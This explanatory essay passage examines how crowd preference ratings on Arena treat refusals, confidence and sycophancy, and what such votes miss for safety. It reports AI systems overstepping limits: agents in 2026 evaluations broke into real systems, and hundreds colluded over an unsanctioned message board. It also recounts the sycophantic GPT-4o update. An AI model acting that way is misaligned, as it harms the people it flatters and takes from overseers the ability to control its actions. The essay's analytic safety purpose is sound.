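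Developers can reduce the penalty for refusing without giving harmful help. In Pasch's data, the win rate of ethical refusals was 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of length. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people rated answers to a mix of harmless and harmful requests. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its answers, while the user's intent explained almost none. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

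A model can also rank high while frequently raising moral objections. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models gave ethical reasons for 70% of their refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 92%. Opus 4.6 was still seventh on Arena's text leaderboard in November. Refusals are probably rare enough in ordinary chat that they do little to lower a strong model's rank.

Refusals may lower some models' ratings by much more in total. In one experiment, researchers took Arena votes on prompts without a single correct answer and reversed those in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Reversing votes is a drastic correction, and leaving out math and coding makes refusals a larger share of the data, but a model's rank can still depend partly on how voters treat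 refusals.

A model's rank can depend on how cautious its rivals are. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena data to estimate how refusals affect which models people choose. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete with them on risky prompts. A permissive model can therefore win votes on those prompts without being more capable.

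### Do voters reward agreement?

A refusal is easy to recognize, but an answer that wrongly agrees with the user can look like a good one. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare answers on 40 traits in 10,000 English-language Arena battles from the summer of 2024. The paper scored each trait from −1 to 1, based on how well the trait predicted the votes and how often the two answers differed on it.

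Factual correctness scored 0.11, and making confident statements scored 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, the same as refusing. So voters do seem to reward accuracy, but they also reward confidence, which is only useful when the model is right. (The scores are correlations, and an AI model decided which answer was more accurate.)

Agreeing with the user, even when the user is wrong, was one of the traits tested but not one of the five that voters favored most. However, the score gives little weight to rare traits, so it can be low even when voters have a strong preference. For example, the answers differed in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 battles, so offensiveness scored just 0.005. Yet the more offensive answer won 87% of those 70 battles, though some of those users may have asked for a rude answer. A strong preference for answers that agree with false claims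 could also have little effect on the score.

The experiment on receptive advice described earlier changed only the advice's tone, so it couldn't test whether people reward a model for changing its conclusion to please them.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested a related problem, in which a model that has no answer can either make one up or say so. People were most satisfied with genuine answers, but they liked made-up answers better than refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but people still preferred the made-up answers. The study used satisfaction ratings, not votes between two models, but an Arena voter who can't check the facts has the same reason to choose an invented answer over an honest "I don't know".

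### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of user approval making a model less safe comes from ChatGPT, not Arena. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

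User feedback contributed in two ways. The first was in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals and trains it to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. So the buttons were probably one of several causes.

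User feedback also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

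Those user tests are the closest link to Arena, because OpenAI's standard measures for them include people's preferences between two answers shown side by side, which an Arena battle also records. We don't know whether the withdrawn version would have gained points on Arena. Most Arena votes follow a single exchange with anonymous models, while some people repeatedly ask ChatGPT for personal advice. But a developer that privately tests several versions on Arena and releases the most popular one could make the same mistake.

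### What two answers can't show

Voters can only penalize a failure they see. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes in mid-November, and the failure would have a 65% chance of never appearing in that many battles. Even if the model lost the vote every time the failure appeared, an evenly matched model's rating would fall by less than 0.04 points on average. Yet with a million conversations a day, the model would give such advice about 100 times a day.

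More votes wouldn't solve the problem of rare failures, because their effect on a model's rating would stay just as small. Safety testers instead count failures directly, and write prompts that are likely to cause them. Even then, it takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Other failures appear only when a model has tools and time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

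In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

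Someone comparing two answers about a Python error could not have predicted this behavior, which depended on a network connection, a long task and, in OpenAI's case, hundreds of other agents. Arena's agent leaderboard covers longer tasks, but it measures whether the user is satisfied and whether the model's commands run without errors. An agent that broke into a server to finish a job could do well on both if the user didn't notice.

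Dangerous skills are also hard to detect from crowd votes. If someone asks a model to help design a biological weapon and it refuses, voters don't learn whether it could have helped. If it answers, an ordinary voter can't tell whether the instructions would work. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes separate checks for such risks, including testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons and having testers try to break its safeguards.

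*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that evaluation by preference only weakly constrains factual correctness, honesty and safety. That seems right for honesty, since voters catch some errors, but a text rating puts almost no constraint on dangerous skills or the behavior of agents.

### Should a high rating prompt closer testing?

Ratings could still help identify models that deserve safety tests. If a little-known company releases a model that anyone can download, and its rating is within a few points of the leaders, the model is probably capable enough to test. The comparison with capability benchmarks showed that ratings separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, and a false alarm would only lead to some unnecessary testing.

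The threshold is hard to set. A rule that covered only the top 15 text models in November 2026 would have missed GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite their high scores on the Intelligence Index. Extending the rule to GPT-5.2, in 108th place, would flag a quarter of the leaderboard.

A safety warning based on Arena's rankings would often come too late. Arena lists a public model only after it has received 1,000 votes, and a developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. Private testing produces scores earlier, but Arena doesn't publish them. A model that a company uses only internally may never appear in an Arena battle.

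Developers now want a high rank, but some would prefer a lower one if a high rank led to expensive tests or legal duties. They could lower a model's rating by making its answers shorter or having it refuse more often, or avoid a rating by keeping it off Arena. A low rating should therefore never excuse a model from testing, but a surprisingly high one is a good reason to test a model that nobody has examined yet.

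Ratings are even less useful as a sign of how many people a model reaches. No OpenAI model was in the top 15 in November, although ChatGPT is one of the most widely used chatbots in the world. Vote counts are also a poor guide to reach. Arena chooses which models appear in battles, so a model's vote count mostly reflects how often and for how long Arena has shown it. Reach matters for safety because a rare failure harms more people in a widely used product. The EU's AI Act includes the number of registered users among its criteria for systemic risk in general-purpose models. A regulator who wants to know a model's reach should ask the company for its user numbers.
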